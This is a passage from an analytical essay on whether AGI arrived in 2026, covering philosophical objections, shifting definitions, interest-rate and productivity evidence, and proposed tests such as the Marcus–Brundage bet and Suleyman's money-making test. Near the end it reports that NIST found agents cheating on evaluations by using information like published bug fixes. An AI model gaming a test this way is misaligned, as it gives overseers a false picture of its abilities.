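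The reply about the chess master has the same limit. It is right that a skill is no worse for taking longer to learn, but the comparison assumes the training is over, and many jobs keep requiring new skills.

### Does it matter how a system gets its answers?

Some critics think no list of test results could show general intelligence. In the Daily Nous debate, the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could in principle pass any written test. People would call those who filled in the table intelligent, but nobody would call the table itself intelligent. Maudlin concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. When people infer intelligence from someone's behaviour, they rely on knowing that the person has a human brain and isn't reading from a phone. On this view, demanding more evidence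 from a machine is not prejudice.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had rejected this kind of requirement in 2023. They argued that how a system was built shouldn't matter if it passes a good test, and that people should improve any test that is inadequate.

Maudlin is right that behaviour alone can't logically prove intelligence, but his lookup table is a poor explanation of this year's results. Looking up stored answers explains much of what models know about physics, but very little of how they handle problems no one has solved. Somebody has to know an answer before storing it, and nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The models also hadn't seen ARC Prize's private games.

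Will Conner, another participant, thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them. He found the comparison with an oracle far too brief an answer. The comparison is a decent answer if the question is only whether the system can think, but it doesn't help Huang, whose March example needed an agent to notice an opportunity and build a company around it. Physics agents have difficulty changing direction, which suggests that agents are weak at taking initiative, whether or not general intelligence requires it.

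Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a more technical objection. Since *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he has argued that human-level AI needs an internal model of the world that predicts the effects of its actions, and that making language models bigger won't be enough. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is partial evidence against him. As it played, it wrote compact symbolic descriptions of each game, including where the pieces were and what each control did. Those descriptions are a world model in the ordinary sense, but only of a small grid with a few buttons. A kitchen is much harder to describe, and agents that draw mismatched views of the same house evidently lack a dependable grasp of physical space.

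Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of this kind, felt vindicated. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Three months of evidence mostly support him. The same generation of models that finished the games failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff and lost money in all 15 of Andon Labs' businesses. However, his prediction that AI will do worse outside mathematics doesn't show that it isn't general, because he doesn't say how well an AGI would have to do there.

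### Is an uneven profile a lack of generality?

Everyone in this dispute agrees that AI's abilities are uneven. Chen and colleagues consider this a difference between kinds of mind. People can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but nobody counts that against human intelligence. Majumdar pointed out that human abilities are uneven too.

One problem with this defence, as the philosopher Daniel Story noticed, is that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks that humans can do, and then call it bias when critics point to human tasks that AI can't do. *Turing cycles* (2026) also argues that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. An alien that could communicate only by radio might have general intelligence of its own kind and still fail a definition based on human tasks. Chen and colleagues make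 a good case that AI is intelligent across a very wide range, but most people take "AGI has arrived" to mean something stronger, that AI can do nearly everything a person can do with their mind.

Some weaknesses make an AI agent less general, not just less like a human, and their seriousness depends on how many different tasks need the weak ability. A colour-blind chemist needs help with a few experiments, but a chemist who can't remember yesterday's results, or who invents a reading whenever an instrument fails, will have trouble with all of them. Lacking a body is therefore a minor limitation for mental work. It is much more serious if an agent is a poor judge of what it knows or makes little lasting improvement with practice, because these weaknesses affect law, medicine, management and research alike.

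These weaknesses can shrink. Argon's low rate of guessing shows that one is already partly solved, and better notes may reduce the other. An argument from the jagged profile therefore needs current evidence. A score of 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 could support it in June but was out of date by September.

### Have the definitions moved?

People who think AGI is here often accuse doubters of changing the definition whenever a machine meets it. Playing chess, holding a conversation and proving theorems all once seemed to require intelligence, but each time a program succeeded, critics decided that the task hadn't required general intelligence after all. The comparison with chess came up again in September, when OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluids. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster,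 who called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

Sometimes the critics had good reason to change their minds. Before Deep Blue, people could reasonably believe that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would be able to do much else. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory showed that a machine could win at chess without general intelligence. But this reasoning becomes circular if a critic takes every success to prove only that the task was easier than it looked, because then no evidence could count in AI's favour.

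When OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each new version of ARC-AGI is then another attempt to find such tasks, not a change in the standard. The weakness of this standard is that it depends on how hard people try, since a failure to find such a task might only show that nobody has looked in the right place.

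Definitions of AGI have also become easier to meet. The podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of hype and moving goalposts. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) placed their essay in a long line of breathless predictions, going back to a belief in the 1960s that researchers could solve computer vision in a summer. The essay set a much lower bar than OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which required AGI to outperform people at most paid work. A model that can't do arithmetic reliably, which the essay would accept, is unlikely to do that. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also thought models that could turn $100,000 into $1 million online would probably appear soon. Three years later, agents in the trials described earlier were still struggling to make a profit from $1,000. Huang has used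 at least three standards: human tests in 2023, Fridman's billion-dollar company in March 2026 and the intelligence of an ordinary person in September.

Much of the apparent shifting in the definition of AGI comes from disagreement among different people. The critics who dismissed chess in 1997 are mostly not the ones who dismiss mathematics today, and many of them never said that either would be enough. A fair accusation of changing the definition would compare what a person says now with what that same person said before. According to Williams, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Anyone who did so should take the proof very seriously. Someone who always said that AGI would have to learn a new job as well as a person does can keep waiting for that without changing their definition.

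## Would the arrival of AGI be visible in the economy?

If AI could do most of the work that people do, businesses would eventually use it to produce far more with the same number of people, and wages, prices and output would change throughout the economy. Economists look for such changes because test scores can mislead. Developers can train a model for a benchmark but not for the US productivity figures, which also cover all the messy jobs that benchmarks leave out. However, wars, central banks and much else affect economic data too, and most of the figures describe the past.

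### The interest-rate argument

Interest rates depend on what investors expect, so they could move before AI changed anything else. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy, real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would already be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and may want to borrow. If most people expect this, fewer are willing to lend and interest rates rise. The same would happen if people expected AI to kill everyone, because they wouldn't expect to live to use their savings.

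The simplest version of the argument is an equation that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. Impatience, ρ, is how strongly people prefer having something now to having it later, and it includes the risk of dying before then. The last term, σ, is how willing people are to let their standard of living vary over time. If σ is low, people want a steady standard of living, so they borrow more when they expect to be richer, which raises the interest rate further.

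For illustration, Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1, so expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. The link looks weaker in practice. Using growth forecasts and bond yields from many countries, they estimated that each extra percentage point of expected growth goes with a real rate 0.2 to 1 points higher, or 0.53 on average. At that average, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add about 4.2 points to the real rate instead of 8, which would still be easy to see.

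Basil Halperin, one of the three economists, applied the argument after Huang's September post. He told Roytburg that, as a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth adds roughly a point to real interest rates, so the growth of 10% or more that some AI executives predict would mean real rates near 10%. Real rates were far below that, and GPT-6 Astra's release had barely moved them. They have not jumped since, and the real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

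Real rates have nevertheless risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to tech companies' spending on AI. In March, he said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that a 30-year real rate of 2.75% was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He doesn't believe that expected growth has also risen by three or four points since 2021, although his rule of thumb, taken literally, would imply that it has. Most groups in a survey he helped run expected AI to add about half a point to growth.

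### What if investors think AGI is only possible?

The Ramsey rule in its simple form assumes that investors are certain about the future. Suppose instead that they see some chance, q, of 10% growth in each of the next 30 years, and otherwise expect 2%. In the fast-growth future they end up 17 times richer, so a bond that pays $100 in 30 years would hardly matter to them. In the slow one they are only 1.8 times richer and would be glad of the money. The slow future therefore counts for more in what they will pay for the bond. With the same values of ρ and σ as before, the 30-year real rate is roughly:

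r = ρ + (q × 1.10⁻³⁰ + (1 − q) × 1.02⁻³⁰)^(−1/30) − 1

| Chance of 10% growth | Average expected growth | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 4% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 6% | 5.0% |
| 75% | 8% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 11.0% |

A one-in-four chance of an enormous boom adds less than a percentage point to interest rates, an increase that ordinary movements in rates could easily hide. Halperin accepted a similar limit on the Mercatus Center podcast, where he said that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates and that his test only rules out extreme growth within a short time.

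AGI might also arrive without causing extreme growth. Chow and colleagues wrote about "transformative AI", which in their optimistic scenario makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. An agent that matched people at every computer job would still depend on them for physical work such as laying bricks and driving lorries. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a similar limit within mental work. As long as production needs some human thinking that AI can't replace, that thinking limits growth and is well paid. If AI can replace all of it, growth speeds up until machines and buildings become the limit. Today's real interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors as a group don't expect explosive growth, but weak evidence about AGI.

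### Could investors be wrong?

Real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a blog post. They thought this meant that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were radically underestimating it.

Anyone who believes in the second possibility can bet on it. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years, after inflation, costs about $41 at a real rate of 3% and about $17 at 6%. An investor who was sure that rates would double could borrow such bonds, sell them at $41 and, if rates did double, buy them back at $17. If many well-informed people did this, their selling would push rates up. But the bet could take years to pay off, and people confident about AI can put their money into AI companies instead.

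*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. People who decide on data centres therefore seem more optimistic than people who buy bonds. But the two groups may not disagree about AGI, since a company can earn a great deal from AI even if the economy grows at its usual pace.

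Other forces also move interest rates. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Investors were then waiting for inflation figures and expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December, according to Morningstar's *U.S., Eurozone Bond Yields Rise Ahead of Inflation, Rates Outlook* (2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields from late February to late September was in real rates, so inflation can't explain that longer climb. But central banks and heavy borrowing can raise real rates without any change in expected growth. In the data that Chow and colleagues used, changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

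### How bond yields moved when new models came out

One way to isolate AI's effect on markets is to look at the days around AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If a new model made investors expect faster growth, the Ramsey rule would predict higher yields. Instead, long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

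To check whether this was a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, yields fell further than chance would easily explain, even after a correction for testing many bonds. Over 30 days on either side, the corrected result was not statistically significant.

Halperin told Roytburg that the pattern "would suggest that the market on average has been disappointed". *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the large bond investor PIMCO, also interprets falling rates around releases as a sign that investors are lowering their long-run expectations. Andrews and Farboodi's results fit this reading badly. They compared each release with forecasts of AGI's arrival on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The forecast date moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. If investors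 were disappointed, yields should have fallen when AGI seemed further away, but they fell mainly when it seemed closer.

The effect also looks suspiciously large. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, each release would have cut expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points over 30 releases. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress made investors that pessimistic. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, makes a similar point about an earlier version of the results, which implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 alone had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 points.

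Some economists think good news about AI could lower interest rates. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI moves wealth to people who own shares, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to lose out, so they save more. The real rate on safe bonds falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). But in another of Maresca's papers, which Blockworks describes, rates rise because people rush to buy a share of AI's future earnings before their own work loses its value.

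Hanno Lustig, writing with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubts that lower yields mean lower growth expectations. They attribute the lower yields to safer bonds, since faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases.

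If good models can predict either a rise or a fall in interest rates as AGI approaches, ordinary rates are weak evidence of whether it is near. A real rate of 10% in a stable, rich country would still be striking, because few things other than AGI could cause it.

### Nvidia fell and CoreWeave rose

Share prices are even harder to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang's September post, Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power on Nvidia's chips, rose 15%. Nvidia had also fallen 0.3% after the podcast in March. Roytburg reports a mundane explanation from the analyst Gil Luria: Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead, so investors sold Nvidia shares to buy companies that depend heavily on OpenAI, such as CoreWeave.

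CoreWeave's shares also make large jumps on other days. They rose 13% on the morning of 12 November, in what 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Climbs 13% as AI Infrastructure Names Rally Together* (2026) calls a sector-wide rebound. Nvidia's shares were up about 9% that morning, the day it announced Huang's resignation. Andrews and Farboodi also looked at Nvidia's shares around the 30 model releases they studied and found no consistent movement, whether or not AGI seemed to be getting closer.

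Even a clear reaction to AGI could go either way. The profits might go to companies that weren't on the stock market, as neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in September. Competition might keep profits low, or a government might seize the technology. Higher interest rates would also make future profits worth less today. For a company whose profits grow at a steady rate:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth of profits)

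Suppose a company will earn $10 billion next year, its profits grow by 3% a year and investors require a return of 8%. It is worth $10 billion ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or $200 billion. If AGI then raises profit growth to 8%, but interest rates also rise and investors require 16%, the company is worth $10 billion ÷ (0.16 − 0.08), or $125 billion. Its shares have lost more than a third of their value even though its profits are growing faster. Nvidia's 2% fall is therefore compatible with investors believing Huang, ignoring him or reacting to something else.

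### Building AI and using it

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, and AI contributed to it, partly because companies spent so much building it. If a company pays American builders and suppliers $4 billion for a data centre, that adds $4 billion to US output even if the building stands empty. Halperin puts the large technology firms' capital spending at about 2% of US output a year. If it doubled in 2026, as forecasters expected, the increase would equal about 1% of output, minus the cost of imported chips.

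Gains from using AI should appear in productivity, or output per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. That is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. It does not look like the effect of adding millions of capable new workers.

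But the figure could hardly have tested Huang's September claim, because OpenAI released Astra on 4 September, less than four weeks before the quarter ended.

Most businesses don't use AI yet either. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures that about a quarter of US businesses use it, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of employees use it daily. If each of those employees got 10% more done, total output would rise by about 1.6%, spread over the years it took them to adopt the tools. That gain would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars but would still be hard to detect in the productivity figures.

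Companies' own reports aren't much more encouraging. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of respondents said that AI had affected their operating profit at all, a share no higher than before. Some of the others may have benefited without keeping the money, for example by cutting prices to match a competitor. A gain in one task can also lead to a much smaller gain in what a company produces. In software, AI increased coding much more than releases.

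Employees' shrinking share of US income does look like what believers in AGI would predict, since replacing workers with agents would move income from employees to the owners of companies and computers. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

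However, employees' share was already falling long before language models existed. The building boom may also have reduced it without agents replacing anyone. Nvidia took in $96 billion in one quarter with roughly 40,000 employees, or about $2.4 million each, so much of that money went to profits instead of wages. The case that agents are responsible would be stronger if the share were falling fastest in the industries that use them most, and if the people they replace had fewer jobs or lower pay.

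### Are the tokens profitable?

Huang's claim in August that AI was generating "profitable tokens" is partly right, since customers do pay for them. By Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, had expected only $90 billion by the end of the year.

An AI company can have revenue, and even a positive margin on its tokens, without making a profit. Suppose it sells $100 of tokens that cost $60 in computing to produce, a margin of 40%. If it also spends $50 on training its next model, it loses $10. Huang could call those tokens profitable even though the company reported a loss.

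Nvidia, which sells the chips, has made the clearest profits. Roytburg describes its August results as the most profitable quarter in the history of capitalism, with revenue up 106% in a year. Its data-centre sales of $89 billion a quarter equal about $356 billion a year, more than three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were collecting from customers. The comparison is rough, because chips last for several years and companies such as Google and Meta also use them in their own products, but it shows how much of the industry's income comes from companies that are still waiting for their investment to pay off. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on running and expanding their businesses than they take in. This is normal early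 in a big investment, whether or not it eventually succeeds.

Even if every token were profitable, that would show only that AI is useful, as spreadsheets are, not that it is general. Selling AI to every industry wouldn't show generality either, since electricity is sold to every industry and isn't intelligent.

Revenue could also understate what AI can do. If several companies sold agents that could fully replace an accountant, competition might drive the price down to little more than the cost of computing. The sellers might then earn less than they do now, even though their customers would save a lot of money. What customers stop paying for would be more informative than revenue. A firm that handed all of its bookkeeping to an agent, with no one kept on to correct it, would be better evidence than a firm that bought an AI subscription for every bookkeeper.

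### The case for delay

People who think AGI is here can reply that important technologies take time to affect productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

Electricity took even longer. The economic historian Paul David compared it with computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw the biggest gains only in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, but this required new buildings and managers who knew how to use them.

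Companies may now be using AI agents the way factories first used electricity, when they replaced the steam engine with a single large motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. An insurer that gives agents to its claims staff but still sends every decision through the same four approvals will save little more than some typing. To gain more, it would have to decide which claims an agent can settle alone, who is responsible for the agent's mistakes, and what the staff should do instead.

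This is a good explanation for ordinary productivity figures so far, but it fits a powerful tool better than it fits AGI. A factory couldn't use small motors without changing its layout. A system that could do a bookkeeper's job could start with the bookkeeper's software, inbox and manager, as a new employee does. Most companies can absorb a new employee within months. If a company has to rebuild its procedures around an agent's weaknesses, the agent isn't yet a substitute for a person.

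Even an AI that was a perfect substitute for human workers would face some delays. Laws require a licensed human for certain work, contracts run for years, and customers may not trust a machine with their money. There may also be too few chips to run enough agents. These obstacles could plausibly hide AGI from the productivity figures for several years, but it would be strange if they hid it for decades.

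### Which signs would be convincing?

The same figure can be strong evidence if it changes and weak evidence if it doesn't. The table shows how three possible observations would change the estimate of someone who thinks there was a 20% chance that AGI arrived in September 2026. The probabilities in the middle columns are invented.

| Observation | Chance of seeing it if AGI arrived | Chance if it didn't | New estimate that AGI arrived |
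|---|---|---|---|
| Normal productivity growth after one year | 95% | 98% | 19.5% |
| Normal productivity growth after ten years | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| Economic growth of 5% a year for five years | 40% | 2% | 83% |

A year of normal productivity growth is only weak evidence against the claim that AGI has arrived, because such a year is likely whether or not the claim is true. The same goes for normal interest rates and for companies that report no extra profit. Ten normal years would be strong evidence against the claim.

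Sustained rapid growth would be much stronger evidence. Halperin notes that US growth reached only about 4% in the dot-com boom and calls 5% "astounding". Rapid growth would be especially convincing if it continued after spending on data centres levelled off, since the gains would then have to come from using AI. Other evidence would be pay and employment falling across many kinds of computer work while the output of that work kept rising, or employers trusting agents with whole jobs in many fields.

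These signs are mainly useful for testing definitions of AGI that refer to paid work, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter. They are less useful for testing definitions based on mental abilities, because a system could match a well-educated adult at everything and still cost more to run than the adult's salary. Astra's run on the ARC-AGI-3 games is a small-scale example, since it cost about 100 times as much as human play. Employers would have little use for such a system until it became cheaper, so it would barely show up in the economy.

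## What test, agreed in advance, could settle the question?

Economic data may take years to show whether AGI has arrived, and people could still argue about what caused any change. Those who disagree about Huang's claim could get an answer sooner by agreeing beforehand on a test and on what each side will concede if it loses. People have tried this with a bet, a pair of forecasting questions, a business challenge and a contract worth billions of dollars.

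### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if, by that date, AI can do at least eight of these ten things:

1. Follow a new film, including the jokes and plot twists, and summarise it accurately.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
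3. Write engaging obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
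9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The loser will donate to a charity that the winner chooses. Marcus would give $2,000, and Brundage would give $20,000. As an ordinary wager, this would make sense for Brundage only if he put his chance of winning above 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Forecasters gave him a 17% chance of winning in January 2025, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

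The bet's terms are unusually careful. Both men must accept the judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so Brundage won't lose simply because nobody tried. The bet also leaves out physical tasks, so it doesn't depend on progress in robotics. Marcus had previously included one, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and in 2022 he helped offer Elon Musk a $500,000 bet on a shorter list, described in Wadhwa and Marcus's *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

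The main loophole is that the rules allow some tailoring to each task, although they forbid using ten completely separate systems. With $1 million and ten weeks per task, a company could tune one model in eight quite different ways, and the judges would have to decide whether the result was still one system. They may also have to judge what AI could have done on a task that nobody attempted.

Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the abilities of a well-educated adult concrete, but very few such adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to manage only four of the tasks, and two more require expert ability. To reach eight, an AI that did all six would still need to do two of the remaining four, which are at the limit of what the best people can do. Both men agree that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality, but doing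 only seven would be weak evidence against it.

Marcus wrote on 3 September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may already be out of date. Teams of agents have written computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, which makes the last task the most likely to be within reach. However, the agreed version of that task requires converting 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without a single failure, which is different from completing one enormous proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an obvious candidate for the discovery task, but a mathematician guided the search. Agents have also mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, but these are much simpler than most video games. The judges have not ruled on any of these cases, and the deadline is more than a year away.

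### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions about when general AI will arrive. The easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics sections of a US college entrance exam and learn an old Atari game. The harder one requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, answer exam questions from many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a detailed model car.

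In October 2025 the forecasters' estimate for the easier question was 17 October 2027. For the harder one it was September 2032, according to a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. Both estimates predate GPT-6 Astra, so they are weak evidence of what forecasters think now.

A public demonstration can settle the easier question, and so can a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two experts of his choice decide by majority vote (Metaculus, 2023). The harder question has similar rules, according to the prediction-market site Manifold. Greg Brockman's announcement of an "AGI era" wouldn't be enough, because the statement has to be about the listed criteria. But a company that made such a statement could settle the question without letting anyone test its system, even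 though it would profit from the publicity.

One system has to meet every criterion, which closes the loophole in the Marcus and Brundage bet. But anyone can train a model for exams and programming problems that have been public for years, and a system could pass all of these tests without being able to hold down a job. Traders in a small play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the market's creator deciding that the first system to pass wasn't really AGI. The model car requirement could cause the opposite mistake, because a system without hands would fail even if it could do every kind of mental work.

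### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, wants to replace the Turing test with a test of whether an AI can make money. He told Bloomberg that imitating human conversation doesn't show whether a system can understand or plan, according to Fortune (2023). In his test, someone gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million "on a retail web platform in a few months" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine). The AI would have to come up with a product, get it made and sell it. In January 2026 he added that it must do so legally, according to Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026).

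This test is close to Huang's example of a viral app, but the bar is much lower and the agent must start from a fixed sum. Suleyman hasn't named a judge, and "make $1 million" could mean sales or profit. If an agent buys $100,000 of goods, sells them for $95,000 and keeps reinvesting all the proceeds at the same 5% loss, its total sales pass $1 million in the fifteenth round, when it has about $46,000 left.

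Requiring a profit of that size would fix this problem, but an agent could still pass by luck. In a fair gamble, a player has a one-in-ten chance of multiplying her money by ten before losing it, so if ten agents each took that gamble, at least one would probably pass. An agent selling goods online could take a similar gamble by spending all its money on one risky product.

Hackaday objects that most people would fail the test too, and that a simple program for picking investment funds might pass. The time limit rules out the investment program, since $100,000 growing at 7% a year takes about 34 years to reach $1 million. The objection about people is harder to answer if the test is for general intelligence, but Suleyman doesn't use it for that. According to Information Age, he wants to know whether a machine can have a meaningful impact on the world, not "whether the machine is intelligent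 as such". He calls what the test measures "artificial capable intelligence", a milestone on the way to AGI.

*Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter post based on an interview with Suleyman, claims that agents are already passing his test. This claim is hard to reconcile with the trials in which the best models lost money on businesses that started with $1,000.

### A contract that depended on AGI

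Billions of dollars once depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI. Under their 2019 agreement, Microsoft could sell products based on OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Kahn, OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. OpenAI could therefore have gained by declaring AGI early, since that would have ended Microsoft's rights.

OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI by profit instead. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under that definition, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant can check how much a company has earned, but not whether its systems are able to generate $100 billion. Profit is also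 a poor sign of generality, since a narrow product can be very profitable and competition can keep an AGI's profits low.

Microsoft (2025) announced a better arrangement in October of that year, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue depended on the outcome, so neither company should have been the judge. But the panel would act only after a declaration, so OpenAI could have chosen the timing. The announcement didn't name the experts or include the definition they would use.

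The panel apparently never had to decide. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Neither Microsoft's announcement nor OpenAI's version of the terms mentions AGI. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. That seems right, because the payments and licence now have fixed end dates. The agreement therefore didn't require anyone to verify Brockman's claim when he announced the "AGI era" five months later.

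| Attempt | Who judges | How someone could game it | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Brundage's bet | A panel that both men accept | Tune the system separately for each task | Strong evidence of generality in mental work |
| Metaculus's questions | The developers, or the question's author and two experts | Train for the published tests, or vouch for one's own system | A range of skills, but not the ability to do a job |
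| Suleyman's test | Nobody named | Take large risks, or count sales as earnings | Business ability, if the agent can repeat it |
| The reported $100 billion threshold | OpenAI and Microsoft | Argue over what a system is "able" to earn | Commercial success |
| The 2025 expert panel | Independent experts | Choose when to declare AGI | Whatever the unpublished definition required |

### What a fair test needs

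The tasks have to be new. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reviewed records of past tests and found that agents had cheated. One problem it describes is "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information it wouldn't have in a realistic setting, such as a published fix for the bug it is repairing. A business trial largely avoids this problem because the agent can't look up future demand for its product.

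Before the test, the organisers also have to name the people whose results the agent must match. An agent could beat a random group of adults at running a company and still do much worse than experienced founders. Both comparisons are useful, but someone who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the one that supports their view.

Both groups need the same budget, and it has to include the cost of computing. Agent evaluations often ignore differences in cost, according to work on a common leaderboard that Lassiter and Bent describe. If a programmer spends ten hours rescuing an agent's website, the organisers should record what she did and charge her time to the agent's budget. Otherwise the test could end up measuring the work of a team's staff instead of the agent's autonomy.

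The test has to count every attempt, including those the owner abandons in the first week. If a company runs 1,000 agents and announces only the best result, readers can't tell how often the agents succeed. The simplest way to ensure that every attempt is counted is to register each agent before it starts.

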